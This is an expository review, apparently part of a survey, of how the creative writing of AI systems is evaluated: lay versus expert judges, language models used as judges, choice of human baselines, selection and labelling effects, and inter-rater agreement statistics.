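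To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with children's poems, ten by published poets such as Shel Silverstein and ten by amateurs on a family poetry website. The preference for amateurs disappeared. The professionals scored higher on most qualities, but none of the differences was significant, and the researchers calculated that they would need hundreds of poems to detect differences of this size. Difficulty therefore seems to explain why the beginners came first in the earlier experiment, but not why lay judges still couldn't clearly tell the two groups apart when the poems were easy.

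### Is publication a fair standard?

The first result is reversed only if the poems in *Poetry* really are better. Lamb and colleagues assumed that the editors of poetry magazines are experts whose choices reflect how creative a poem is, but acknowledged that this is debatable. Sawicki and colleagues, who later reused the poems, defended the assumption by comparing it with computer science, where people generally expect a paper in a prestigious journal to be better than an unreviewed one.

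The analogy is weaker than it looks because a reviewer can check a proof or rerun a program, whereas an editor relies on taste and has a particular readership to please. A clear, moving poem might do badly at a magazine whose editors prefer allusive ones, and an editor might accept a weak poem from a famous poet. A further problem is that the middle group's poems differ from the others in subject as well as prestige, because several of its magazines, such as *Abyss & Apex* and *Goblin Fruit*, specialise in science fiction or fantasy.

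The standard is much more convincing for the top and bottom groups. Editors had chosen the top group from many submissions, while experienced moderators had found nothing to praise in the bottom group and had told most of the poets to read introductory articles on how to improve. Individual poems may be in the wrong group, but it would be surprising if the thirty beginners' poems were better on average than the top group by the standards of people who write and study poetry.

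The study lacks a panel of poets who answer the same questions about the same poems without knowing where the poems appeared. Such a panel might have agreed with the editors or admired some of the beginners' poems. The experiment therefore compares lay judges with an institution's choices, and it can't show how large the gap between lay and expert scores would have been.

The result is a problem for evaluations of machine poetry regardless of which poems are better. In the PoeLM study, lay judges ranked volunteers' five-minute poems almost as high as those of renowned poets. If lay judges prefer plain verse by amateurs, a program can outscore professional poets by writing like an amateur. Its builders could then present lay readers' preference for easy poems as evidence that the program had surpassed professional poets.

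### Two groups of readers, the same pairs

Lay and expert judges can also disagree in pairwise comparisons. The clearest evidence comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, in which 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and 516 general readers judged the same pairs of texts. The general readers were all college graduates from Britain or the United States, recruited online.

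The trained writers first wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Virginia Woolf and Han Kang. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did the same from identical instructions, which contained 20 sample passages by the author and a description of what the new passage should cover. This produced 150 pairs of one human and one machine passage. Three trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair without knowing the sources. They chose the better-written passage and, with the author's original passage in front of them, the one that better captured the author's style. The trained readers were the people who had written the human passages, but nobody judged their own work.

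The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a narrower set of texts. They made 30 versions, each trained on the complete works of one living author. The training material left out the original passages that the writers were imitating. Each version wrote one passage, which three trained readers and 21 general readers compared with each of the three human passages for that author.

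The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which divide the odds that readers chose the machine's passage by the odds that they chose the human one. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a lower number favours the human writers. These ratios look more dramatic than they are. If readers choose the machine's passage with probability p, the odds for the machine are p/(1−p) and the odds for the human are the reverse, so the ratio is

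odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that readers chose the machine's passage about 27 per cent of the time. The paper describes this as an eightfold preference for the human passage, but readers did not choose it eight times as often as the machine's. The table includes these percentages, which for the fine-tuned model match the probabilities in the paper. It also gives kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

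| Readers | Question | Model | Odds ratio | Machine chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Style | Prompted | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Trained | Quality | Prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| General | Style | Prompted | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| General | Quality | Prompted | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Trained | Style | Fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Trained | Quality | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
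| General | Style | Fine-tuned | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |
| General | Quality | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

Trained readers preferred the writing quality of human passages to that of passages from prompted models (95 per cent interval for the odds ratio, 0.06 to 0.28), while general readers preferred the models' passages (1.53 to 2.15). The intervals are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

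In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report on the experiment with 131 lay judges and give a higher figure for the experts, who preferred the human writing in 82.7 per cent of cases. The difference may come from counting the majority choice of three experts instead of each expert's choice. If each expert independently prefers the human passage 73 or 74 per cent of the time, a majority of three will prefer it about 83 per cent of the time.

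After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine's passages on both questions. The trained readers' preference on quality was modest, at 58 per cent, with an interval from about 52 to 63 per cent. But their kappa on quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67, so they agreed more than before about individual pairs, and most of the machine's wins and losses were clear. The general readers liked the machine's writing more on average, but their kappas were low, so knowing one reader's choice did little to predict another's on the same pair.

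The fine-tuned results rest on just 30 machine passages, all from versions of one model, whereas the prompted ones cover 50 authors and three models. Still, the shift among trained readers is very large, apparently because fine-tuning removed mannerisms they had been reacting to. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, identified 97 per cent of the prompted passages and only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, trained readers liked a text less the higher its Pangram score, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of this effect. General readers did not mark down texts with high scores.

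In interviews afterwards, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that the experts were shaken to learn they had preferred machine writing, and some doubted their own sense of what good writing is.

### Different tastes or a missing skill

Lay and expert judges might want different things from a story, or lay judges might miss what experts notice. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue that the two groups have different tastes. They combined five earlier collections, totalling 1,471 stories and 101 judges, and measured 17 features of each story by computer, such as sentence length, vocabulary range and how much the mood varied. For each judge, they trained a program to predict which of two stories the judge had scored higher, and recorded which features helped most.

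The researchers then sorted the judges into two groups by these features alone. One group contained mostly lay readers and the other mostly experts, while literature students were divided between them. For lay readers, the most useful features were sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. In the collection where they often favoured machine stories, those stories had elaborate sentences and a rich vocabulary but were easy to read. For experts, the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone mattered more. The stories they preferred were less cheerful, changed mood more and had looser connections between sentences.

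On this view, studies that disagree about whether machine stories are better or worse can each be right about their own readers. Business students preferred the machine's story in 58 per cent of comparisons in one collection, while critics and professional writers did so in only 2 per cent in another. But the judges were not the only difference, because the students compared machine stories with those of ordinary writers and the critics compared them with stories from *The New Yorker*.

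The sorting into two groups has a similar weakness, because the groups may partly reflect differences between the five collections. No collection had both lay and expert judges, and a feature can help predict a judge's choices only if it varies among the stories that judge read. The study also covers only short fiction.

Lamb and colleagues think lay judges lack a skill. An allusion adds nothing for a reader who doesn't recognise it, and a deliberate break in the metre looks like a mistake to someone who can't hear the metre. A lay judge who gives such a poem a low score has missed the allusion rather than judged it unimportant. On this account, averaging scores from more lay judges doesn't help, because they all miss the same things.

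The question about style in *Readers Prefer* helps to separate these explanations. Readers saw the author's own passage and judged which imitation was closer to it, regardless of which they enjoyed more. If the two groups differed only in taste, they should have given similar answers. Instead, trained readers usually chose the human imitation and largely agreed with one another, while general readers were almost evenly split and hardly agreed at all. That looks like a difference in skill, although trained readers may also have used machine mannerisms as a clue. General readers could still judge style, since they chose the fine-tuned imitations 80 per cent of the time, but they seem to have needed a bigger difference to notice it.

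Differences in taste more plausibly explain the judgements of writing quality. General readers clearly preferred the prompted models' prose, and enjoying smooth, familiar writing isn't a mistake. The experts' closer agreement doesn't prove that they noticed more, because they came from similar writing programmes, where teachers may have taught them to dislike the same things.

The choice of judges depends on the claim a researcher wants to support. Lay judges are well suited to assessing whether the public would enjoy a program's stories, but they are poor judges of how skilfully a sonnet handles its form.

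### Language models on the ninety poems

Experts are expensive. In *Readers Prefer*, the trained readers earned 75 dollars for judging ten pairs on quality. A language model costs almost nothing by comparison, so researchers want to know whether it can replace an expert.

Sawicki and colleagues gave the 90 poems to two models from 2024, Claude-3-Opus and GPT-4o. In the first experiment, the models read one poem at a time and sorted it into one of three levels. The prompt described the levels by where such poems would appear, so the models were directly predicting where each poem was published. In later experiments, the models read many poems together, scored each from 1 to 5 and listed them from best to worst. They had to use the whole scale, giving at least one poem a 1 and at least one a 5.

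The researchers made 100 sets of 15 poems, with five from each level, and averaged each poem's results across its sets. They did this for five criteria. The table shows how closely the results for quality matched the three levels of publication. A correlation of 1 would mean that all the poems from *Poetry* came first, then all those from small magazines, then all the beginners'.

| How the model judged | Claude-3-Opus | GPT-4o |
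|---|---|---|
| One poem at a time, three levels | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| All 90 poems together | 0.57 | – |
| Sets of 15, by score | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Sets of 15, by place in the list | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The lay judges' scores for quality had a correlation of −0.33 on the same measure, and their highest correlation was 0.38, for novelty. Both models therefore predicted what editors would publish far better than lay judges did.

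Sawicki and colleagues attribute the high correlations to having the model rank poems in small sets. But the scores and the ranked lists came from the same responses, so they don't show how well a model would do at either task alone. The difference between their correlations is also tiny. With 30 poems in each level, every swap between neighbouring levels lowers the correlation by one-sixtieth, so Claude's 0.87 is equivalent to eight swaps and its 0.85 to nine. For creativity, GPT-4o's scores had a higher correlation than its lists, at 0.77 against 0.72.

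The improvement from single poems to sets of 15 is much larger, but several things changed at once. The models sorted each single poem once into one of three levels, whereas each poem appeared in an average of about 17 sets, so averaging smoothed out random variation. The question was also different. Comparing poems probably helps a model that rarely gives low ratings, because it has to spread the 15 poems across the scale. One older version of GPT-4 put none of the 90 single poems in the lowest level, and another put only one there.

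A more serious worry is that the models' training data may have included the poems. *Poetry* puts its poems online, where people discuss and copy them, and the forum was also public. A model trained on web pages could have learned that a certain poem appeared in *Poetry*, or that its author is well known. The prompts for the sets also asked the models to list each poem by author and title. If these were the real names, the models weren't judging blind, and the names may account for some of the improvement over single poems. Recognition is plausible, since Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised many of the human poems in *POEMetric*. A fairer test would use poems written after the models were trained, with no names attached.

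A model that had never seen the poems could still use shortcuts. It might have learned that beginners tend to rhyme and state their feelings, and that prestigious magazines tend to print free verse. It could then sort the poems well without distinguishing good free verse from bad. The published averages contain a hint of something similar. Claude placed the poems from *Poetry* highest both for difference from other poems and for similarity to them. Unless the researchers reversed one of these scales before averaging, the model's scores reflected a general assessment of each poem, whatever the question.

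### Models and readers

A language model that agrees with editors does not necessarily agree with readers. In Tutone and colleagues' study of 200 stories, people saw little difference between human and machine stories, rating their creativity 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5 respectively. Under the same blind conditions, a model judge gave the machine stories higher averages on all eleven qualities, and gave every machine story a 5 on six of them, including creativity.

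The model used more of the scale for the human stories, but its scores had little correlation with the readers', at 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The highest correlation was 0.31, for how elaborate a story was, which a judge can partly assess from its length and detail.

Sawicki's experiments could not have revealed a preference for machine writing, because people wrote all 90 poems. Not all model judges have this preference. Gemini preferred the human poems in *POEMetric*, although recognising many of them may have affected the result.

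Models do better at predicting some readers' choices. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected 2,480 pairs of stories for which Reddit users had shown a preference. Claude-3.7-Sonnet, the best of the models without special training, agreed with the users on 73 per cent of pairs. Models trained on more than 43,000 other pairs reached 78 per cent. These figures measure agreement with ordinary readers, whereas Sawicki's team measured agreement with the editors of literary magazines, so a high score on one measure doesn't show that a model would do well on the other.

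In 2026, Singh and colleagues found much weaker agreement in their 30 pairs of stories. A model judge and a human reader reached the same verdict on creative quality in only 40 per cent of pairs, with a kappa of 0.08. They agreed more often, in 63 per cent of pairs, on how well the stories followed the instructions. The model's verdicts on quality were fairly consistent, staying the same in 83 per cent of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the stories.

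Forty per cent of 30 pairs is only 12, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 25 to 58 per cent. Only one person judged each pair, and another might have chosen differently. In a separate part of the study, three people and several models, mainly Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, scored 100 stories. The correlation between the models' scores and the people's average scores ranged from 0.44 for originality to 0.63 for structure. These results don't show that models are better at scoring than comparing, because the two tasks used different sets of stories. Both stories in a pair came from the same model and the same instructions, so they were often close in quality, while the 100 scored stories came from six models of very different ability and were easier to tell apart. An average of three people's scores also depends less on individual taste than one person's choice does.

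### When a model chooses without a clear preference

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) studied the relation between choices and scores more directly by having two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, make every judgement 50 times. The models compared two good answers to each of 29 questions and also scored each answer from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6 per cent of their comparisons went against their own majority verdict, and for one question the figure was 56 per cent. The average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. The models could declare a tie, but they often picked a winner they would not have picked on another try.

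Some choices between equally scored texts are not arbitrary. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. Most answers scored above 9, which leaves little room on the scale for a difference, so a steady choice may reflect a real preference that doesn't show in the scores. An evaluator has to repeat the comparison to find out whether a choice is arbitrary. In this experiment, a single comparison matched the majority of 50 about 87 per cent of the time, and reaching 95 per cent took a vote of 11 comparisons.

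Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer labelled A on 21 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan attributes this mainly to a preference for whichever answer comes first, but GPT-4o-mini had also written all the A answers, so it may have favoured its own work.

Only three of the 29 questions were writing tasks, and the study included no poems. But writing was among the less stable categories, and a choice between two strong poems is the kind of close case in which the verdicts were inconsistent. If a leaderboard is built by asking a model about each pair only once, many of its wins will be unreliable.

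### Newer judges

Most of the models in these studies are now old, and stronger ones may judge better. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the leading models of the time with 26 professional writers, who read short passages of fiction very closely and marked phrases that were original and phrases that did not fit their context. One writer, for instance, judged GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" out of place. The models did much better than chance at identifying both kinds of phrase, and their ratings of novelty matched experts' preferences on a separate set of texts. However, they had particular trouble with phrases that did not fit. A judge with this weakness will tend to reward a striking image whether or not it makes sense in context.

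In a small check reported in *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), a paper on training models, a Qwen3-30B model scored 30 machine-written poems. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with those of one human reader who did not know which method had produced each poem. For 30 meeting summaries, the correlation was 0.89, and the researchers attribute the difference to summaries having facts to check. The correlation for poems is high, but it is based on one reader, whose taste may happen to resemble the model's. A second model, from the Gemma family, gave the poems lower scores, averaging 59 out of 100 compared with 68 for the first, but it put the training methods in a similar order.

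The newest judge in these studies is GPT-6 Astra, in *InsightPro* (November 2026). Three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's, so the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed among themselves. Weaker models agreed with the experts less, down to a correlation of 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B.

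If the same holds for literature, some of the poor results above will already be out of date. It may not, because the experts could judge the research ideas partly on whether they would work, and a poem can't be judged that way. GPT-6 Astra had also generated the ideas for all the systems in the comparison, so the test included no human-written ideas and could not show whether the judge would favour a machine's work over a person's.

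## Which human texts are used for comparison

A finding that a program's writing is "as good as a human's" means little unless the researchers say whose work they compared it with. A program that matches a volunteer who had five minutes to write may be much worse than a prize-winning novelist. The result also depends on how the researchers picked the texts on each side and on whether the judges knew who wrote them.

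### From volunteers to famous poets

The weakest common baseline is work by people who don't normally write, such as PoeLM's volunteers. Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, used similar writers in the first of two experiments. Participants wrote poems for a reward, and GPT-2, a 2019 language model, generated poems from the same opening lines. Heath (2021) reports in *AI vs. Maya Angelou*, a summary of the research, that judges preferred the human poem 57 per cent of the time.

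*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* used poems from *Psí víno*, a Czech magazine whose contributors range from newcomers to critically acclaimed authors, and nonsense verse by three well-known twentieth-century poets. The researchers cut each poem at a natural break, asked GPT-4.5 to write the next stanza, and compared it with the poet's own. When 126 Czech speakers rated how much they liked the stanzas on a scale from 0 to 4, the machine's averaged 2.0 and the poets' 1.4.

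Taking a stanza from the middle of a poem may have lowered the poets' scores, because such a stanza can be hard to follow on its own. The machine's stanzas were also continuations, but readers found them clearer. For the magazine poems, the machine scored 2.49 for making sense and the poets scored 1.61.

Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023) used writing students as both authors and judges. The students and the models all wrote about a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of a comic novel. Marco and colleagues report in *The Reader is the Metric* that the best commercial models equalled or beat the students on fluency and coherence, but the students did better on creativity and subtle humour. The 2023 study had 60 machine stories but only five human ones, so one gifted student could have raised the human average considerably.

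*The Pure Poet*, a 2022 study by Gunser and colleagues, is unusual in comparing GPT-2's writing with two kinds of human text. The model continued texts from first lines by classic authors. In one experiment, 120 people read nine of its continuations and nine newly written by people. In the other, 302 people read nine machine continuations and nine of the classic authors' originals. In both experiments, readers rated the machine's writing as less interesting and less well written than the human texts.

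GPT-2's writing did worse than that of volunteers, while GPT-4.5's did better than that of published poets. The models are years apart, and lay readers may not value what distinguishes a published poet. Results from different studies therefore don't form a single scale on which programs advance step by step.

A stronger baseline lowers the machine's rank score, but if judges rate each poem separately, the machine's ratings should stay about the same.

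### Professional writers and expert judges

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, used a much stronger baseline of 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, by writers including Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from a one-sentence summary of each plot. Ten experts, including literary agents and professors of creative writing, judged the stories without knowing their sources. Three experts read each story.

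The experts answered 14 yes-or-no questions instead of giving scores from 1 to 5. Another group of experts had helped write the questions. The table shows how often stories passed some of these tests.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *The New Yorker* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative pacing | 8.3% | 52.8% | 61.1% | 94.4% |
| Believable setting | 16.7% | 41.7% | 58.3% | 94.4% |
| Original thought | 2.8% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 91.7% |
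| Character development | 8.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 61.1% |
| Meaning beneath the surface | 2.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 88.9% |
| All 14 tests | 8.7% | 27.9% | 30.0% | 84.7% |

The experts also ranked the four stories that shared a plot, and put the *New Yorker* story first in 32 of 36 rankings (89 per cent). The rankings agree with the tests, but they give little indication of how large the gap is, because the human stories could have gained only four more first places if the machine stories had been even worse. The rankings separated Claude and GPT-4 more clearly than the tests did. The two models passed almost the same share of tests, but Claude came second nearly twice as often as GPT-4.

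The *New Yorker* writers chose their own subjects, while the models had to build a story on a summary of someone else's. In *Pron vs Prompt*, Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues (2024) criticised this difference and gave the same task to GPT-4 Turbo and Patricio Pron, an award-winning novelist who writes in Spanish. Each proposed 30 titles for imaginary films, and then both wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for all 60 titles.

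Six critics and literary scholars scored the texts from 0 to 3. Pron averaged 1.94 for creativity, roughly double GPT-4's score. For originality of style, Pron averaged 1.70, while GPT-4 averaged 0.36 in Spanish and 0.63 in English. Experts gave GPT-4 the top mark for creativity in eleven of 360 judgements, but no text received it from more than one expert.

The gap remained when the human and the machine had the same task, so the difference in tasks in *Art or Artifice?* probably doesn't explain all of the *New Yorker* stories' lead. But this comparison used only one human writer, Pron, and film synopses rather than finished stories.

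Both contests are now of historical interest, because their models date from 2023 and early 2024. Later evidence from experts is mixed. The experts in *POEMetric* still preferred the human poems, whereas the trained readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* switched to preferring the machine's writing after fine-tuning. The human texts in that second comparison were trained writers' imitations of famous authors, not work by those authors.

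### Famous poets and lay judges

Porter and Machery (2024) supplied the best-known result in favour of machine poetry with *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, an article in the journal *Scientific Reports*. The human baseline was very strong and the judges were inexperienced. They took five poems each by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Dickinson, T.S. Eliot, Allen Ginsberg, Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky, a contemporary American poet. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five for each.

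In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five machine-written imitations, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, which is too far below 50 per cent to be chance with so many guesses. Readers noticed a difference but misread it, taking the machine's poems for human ones more often than the reverse. According to a press release from Nature Asia, the five poems they least often attributed to a person were all by real poets.

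In the second experiment, 696 other people rated ten of the poems from 1 to 7 on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. The researchers told one group that a named poet had written each poem and another that an AI program had. They told a third group, of 230 people, nothing about the author. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the data in *Beauty Is Human*. When the third group rated how good the poems were, the machine's poems averaged 5.30 and the poets' averaged 4.18.

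Porter and Machery think readers preferred the machine's poems because they were easier to understand. A busy reader can grasp their mood or theme at once, while the human poems reward closer study. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Davis (2024) accepts this explanation but objects to the headline. Davis found hardly an original thought or phrase in the fifty machine poems, and points out that 90.4 per cent of participants read poetry a few times a year or less.

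Davis also questions the choice of human poets. Most of them didn't write for a mass audience, and readers might have liked Longfellow, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker more. If so, a poet's reputation is a poor guide to how highly lay judges will rate the poems. The experiment shows only that these readers enjoyed simple machine verse more than difficult human verse, not that the machine writes better than Shakespeare.

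### The best poem or a typical one

Suppose a program's poems are on average exactly as good as a poet's and vary just as much. A random poem from each side makes an even contest. If a researcher instead picks the best of n machine poems, and the judges share the researcher's taste, it beats a random human poem with probability

P(machine wins) = n / (n + 1)

because the human poem is the best of all n + 1 poems only once in n + 1 times. The table also gives the machine's expected lead in ratings, assuming that quality follows a bell curve.

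| Machine poems to choose from | Comparisons won | Lead in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 |

Choosing the best of a hundred poems instead of the best of ten adds only eight percentage points to the win rate but almost one standard deviation to the lead in average ratings. Heavy selection therefore affects average ratings more than win rates, at least until the scores reach the top of the scale.

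In practice the effect is smaller, because the person choosing and the judges have different tastes. If their opinions of the poems correlate at 0.3, the lead from choosing among ten shrinks to 0.3 × 1.54, or about 0.46 standard deviations.

Köbis and Mossink tested the effect of selection in their second experiment, which used professional poets' work. GPT-2 produced several poems from the opening lines of each human poem, and the researchers used either a random one or the one they thought best. Judges could reliably identify the randomly chosen poems as machine-written, but not the hand-picked ones. Heath reports that they also preferred the human poems more strongly when the machine's poems were chosen at random. The model was the same in both conditions, so a study that used only one would have given a misleading picture of it.

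Selection is part of a program's ability when the program itself chooses, as PoeLM did among 3,000 candidates. If a person chooses, the result is the work of both the person and the program. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* describes a 2023 experiment with Japanese haiku by Hitsuwari and colleagues, in which readers gave the highest scores for beauty to machine haiku that had involved human intervention. This result doesn't show that the machine could have earned those scores alone.

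Human texts have usually been selected too. Magazine editors reject most submissions, and later readers keep reprinting the old poems they like. The *New Yorker* stories had been selected in this way, while each model supplied a single story per plot. Pron's texts had no such selection because he had to submit one for every title. Porter and Machery used famous poets but avoided very well-known poems, which excluded much of the work that made the poets famous.

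Drawing the human texts at random avoids some of these problems. In *Controllable Generation from Pre-trained Language Models via Inverse Prompting* (2021), researchers drew poems at random from *Quan Tang Shi*, a 1705 collection of mostly Tang-dynasty verse, and paired each with a machine poem of the same title. Online players who were asked to pick the human poem chose correctly in 2,460 of 4,592 pairs, or 53.6 per cent. Because the collection, whose title means "Complete Tang Poems", includes minor poems as well as masterpieces, this result does not show that the machine poems nearly equalled the work of the best Tang poets.

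*TPPoet* (2023) compared Persian couplets written by a program with couplets written by people. The 23 judges took the program's couplets for human work 78 per cent of the time and found them more coherent than the human ones. The paper does not conclude that the program wrote better than poets, because the human couplets were a random sample and the judges weren't experts.

Even when texts are drawn at random, the result of a comparison still depends on how the pools they come from were chosen. For *Creating a digital poet* (2026), for example, a computer randomly drew three poems for each reader from a pool of 20 by established poets and three from a pool of 18 by a model that had trained with feedback from human experts.

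### Length, subject, language and fame

Even carefully chosen human texts differ from machine-written ones in ways unrelated to quality, and length is the easiest of these to measure. The models in *Art or Artifice?* wrote stories 20 to 50 per cent shorter than requested, so Chakrabarty and colleagues told them to expand each draft, up to 20 times, until it was within 200 words of the human story. This stopped length from deciding the ranking, but repeated expansion may have padded the stories and lowered their scores for pacing.

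Most researchers match subjects by giving the human and the machine the same title, plot or opening line, but the subject may still help one more than the other. When Pron and GPT-4 wrote from the same titles, GPT-4 scored 57 per cent higher for originality of style with Pron's titles than with its own, while Pron did slightly better with GPT-4's. Pron disliked GPT-4's titles and tried to take them in completely different directions. The choice of titles therefore changed the size of the gap between the two writers under either method.

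Differences in form are harder to remove. Of the 49 ChatGPT poems that Davis analysed (not counting one that simply quoted Chaucer), 42 were in four-line stanzas, most with simple rhyme schemes. A reader who prefers one of them to a poem by Whitman may just prefer rhyme to free verse. Unlike an overall ranking, a separate score for rhyme would help to reveal this.

Old or foreign language can put readers off a poem before they can judge its merits. One of the five human poems in Porter and Machery's rating experiment was by Chaucer, and four of the five Chaucer poems in their collection are in Middle English. The five human poems averaged 4.18. Even if every reader had found the Chaucer poem incomprehensible and given it a 1, the other four would average (5 × 4.18 − 1) / 4, or about 4.98, which is still below the machine's 5.30, so Chaucer alone can't explain the machine's lead. In a ranking,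 an unreadable poem can at worst take last place, however far behind the others it is.

Translating a foreign-language poem makes it readable but adds the translator's choices. Marco and colleagues avoided this by leaving Pron's texts in Spanish for all six experts. But three of the experts read GPT-4's texts in English, so they could have told the two authors apart by language alone. On average, these three were no better at identifying the author than the experts who read everything in Spanish, so they may not have noticed the pattern, though the language could still have affected their scores.

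Judges may also recognise a famous text and know who wrote it. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked beforehand that their experts didn't know the stories and told them not to use search engines. Recognition distorts a pairwise comparison more than a rating, because a judge who recognises one text as Dickinson's can usually work out that the other is the machine's. A model can also copy lines from a famous poem. One of ChatGPT's imitations of Dickinson opened with the whole first stanza of "Hope is the thing with feathers", so a judge who admired that stanza was responding to Dickinson's own writing.

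### Telling judges who wrote the text

In Porter and Machery's study, people who were told that an AI program had written the poems rated them lower on 13 of 14 qualities than people who were told that poets had, whoever the real author was. The difference in overall quality was 0.81 points. Part of the effect may be due to fame, since the human label also named a well-known poet.

The label affected the ratings less than the poems themselves did. Without labels, the machine's poems scored 1.12 points higher than the human ones. If the effects of the label and the poem simply add up, readers who knew who wrote each poem would still have preferred the machine's, by about 0.3 points.

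A ranking might not have shown the effect, because each person saw the same kind of label on all ten poems. If the label lowered all the scores equally, the order would have stayed the same. Labels can change a ranking only when they differ between the texts, and their effect is then largest when the texts are close in quality.

Köbis and Mossink told only some judges which poem in each pair was the machine's. Judges slightly preferred the human poems, but no more strongly when they knew the source. Labels may matter less when people can compare two poems directly. The result may also be specific to GPT-2, so a label might still sway a choice between a human poem and one by a stronger model.

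Judges still guess who wrote a poem when the author's name is withheld. Chen and colleagues found that readers in Porter and Machery's group without labels rated poems they took for human 0.89 points higher than poems they took for machine-written, comparing the same reader's ratings and allowing for differences between the poems. The labels had an effect of about the same size. The Czech readers showed the same pattern, with an average liking of 2.3 for poems they took for human and 1.0 for those they took for machine-written. Neither study can show whether readers mark a poem down because they suspect a machine wrote it or suspect a machine because they dislike the poem.

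Judges may also get better at recognising machine-written texts as they read. Pron's critics became more accurate at spotting GPT-4's texts during the experiment, even though nobody told them the answers. Their later scores may so include some of the penalty that an explicit label would have caused. Researchers can check for this by giving each judge the texts in a different random order and testing whether the machine's scores fall towards the end.

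## How far judges agree

An average score doesn't show how much the judges differed. A poem that averages 3 out of 5 may have received a 3 from everyone, or a 1 from half the judges and a 5 from the other half. Researchers therefore often report an agreement coefficient, a number that summarises how similar the judges' answers were. The same scores can give very high agreement on one coefficient and very low agreement on another.

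### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges sort 100 poems into good and bad, and give the same answer for 70 of them. That sounds respectable, but if each judge calls half the poems good, they would match on about 50 by tossing coins. Kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4. The judges covered two-fifths of the distance between guessing and perfect agreement.

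Chance agreement rises when judges give nearly everything the same answer. If two judges each call 90 of 100 poems bad, they would match on 82 by chance, so matching on 85 gives a kappa of only 0.17.

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021), three English teachers rated 200 stories by GPT-2 from 1 to 5. All three agreed exactly on grammar for 24.5 per cent of the stories and on relevance to the prompt for 25.5 per cent. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient that allows for chance, was 0.00 for grammar and 0.54 for relevance. The teachers gave mostly 4s and 5s for grammar, so their scores could easily match by chance, while their relevance scores covered much more of the scale. Even careful judges can therefore have a coefficient near zero when the texts hardly differ.

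### Why the coefficients differ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of judges, even if some of them skipped texts, and it can treat a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5.

Kendall's W measures how far judges agree when they rank texts. The researcher adds up the places each text received. The more the judges agree, the more these totals differ. W is the variation in the totals divided by the largest variation possible.

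The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts. One version counts differences in the judges' strictness as disagreement, and another ignores them.

Take a strict judge who gives four poems 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge who gives the same poems 2, 3, 4 and 5:

| Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, ignoring strictness | 1.00 |
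| Intraclass correlation, counting strictness | 0.77 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, assuming equal steps | 0.71 |
| Kappa, counting only exact matches | −0.23 |

Rankings don't record how strictly each judge scores, so judges with identical opinions can produce a high W when they rank texts and a low alpha when they rate them. Belz and Kow avoided this problem by calculating W for both of their methods.

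W also has a different starting point. Random rankings by two judges give an average W of 0.5, and random rankings by five judges give 0.2. To compare W with an ordinary correlation between two judges, a researcher can convert it:

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

where m is the number of judges. For the five experts on Chinese painting, the W of 0.795 for comparisons becomes 0.74, and the 0.697 for ratings becomes 0.62.

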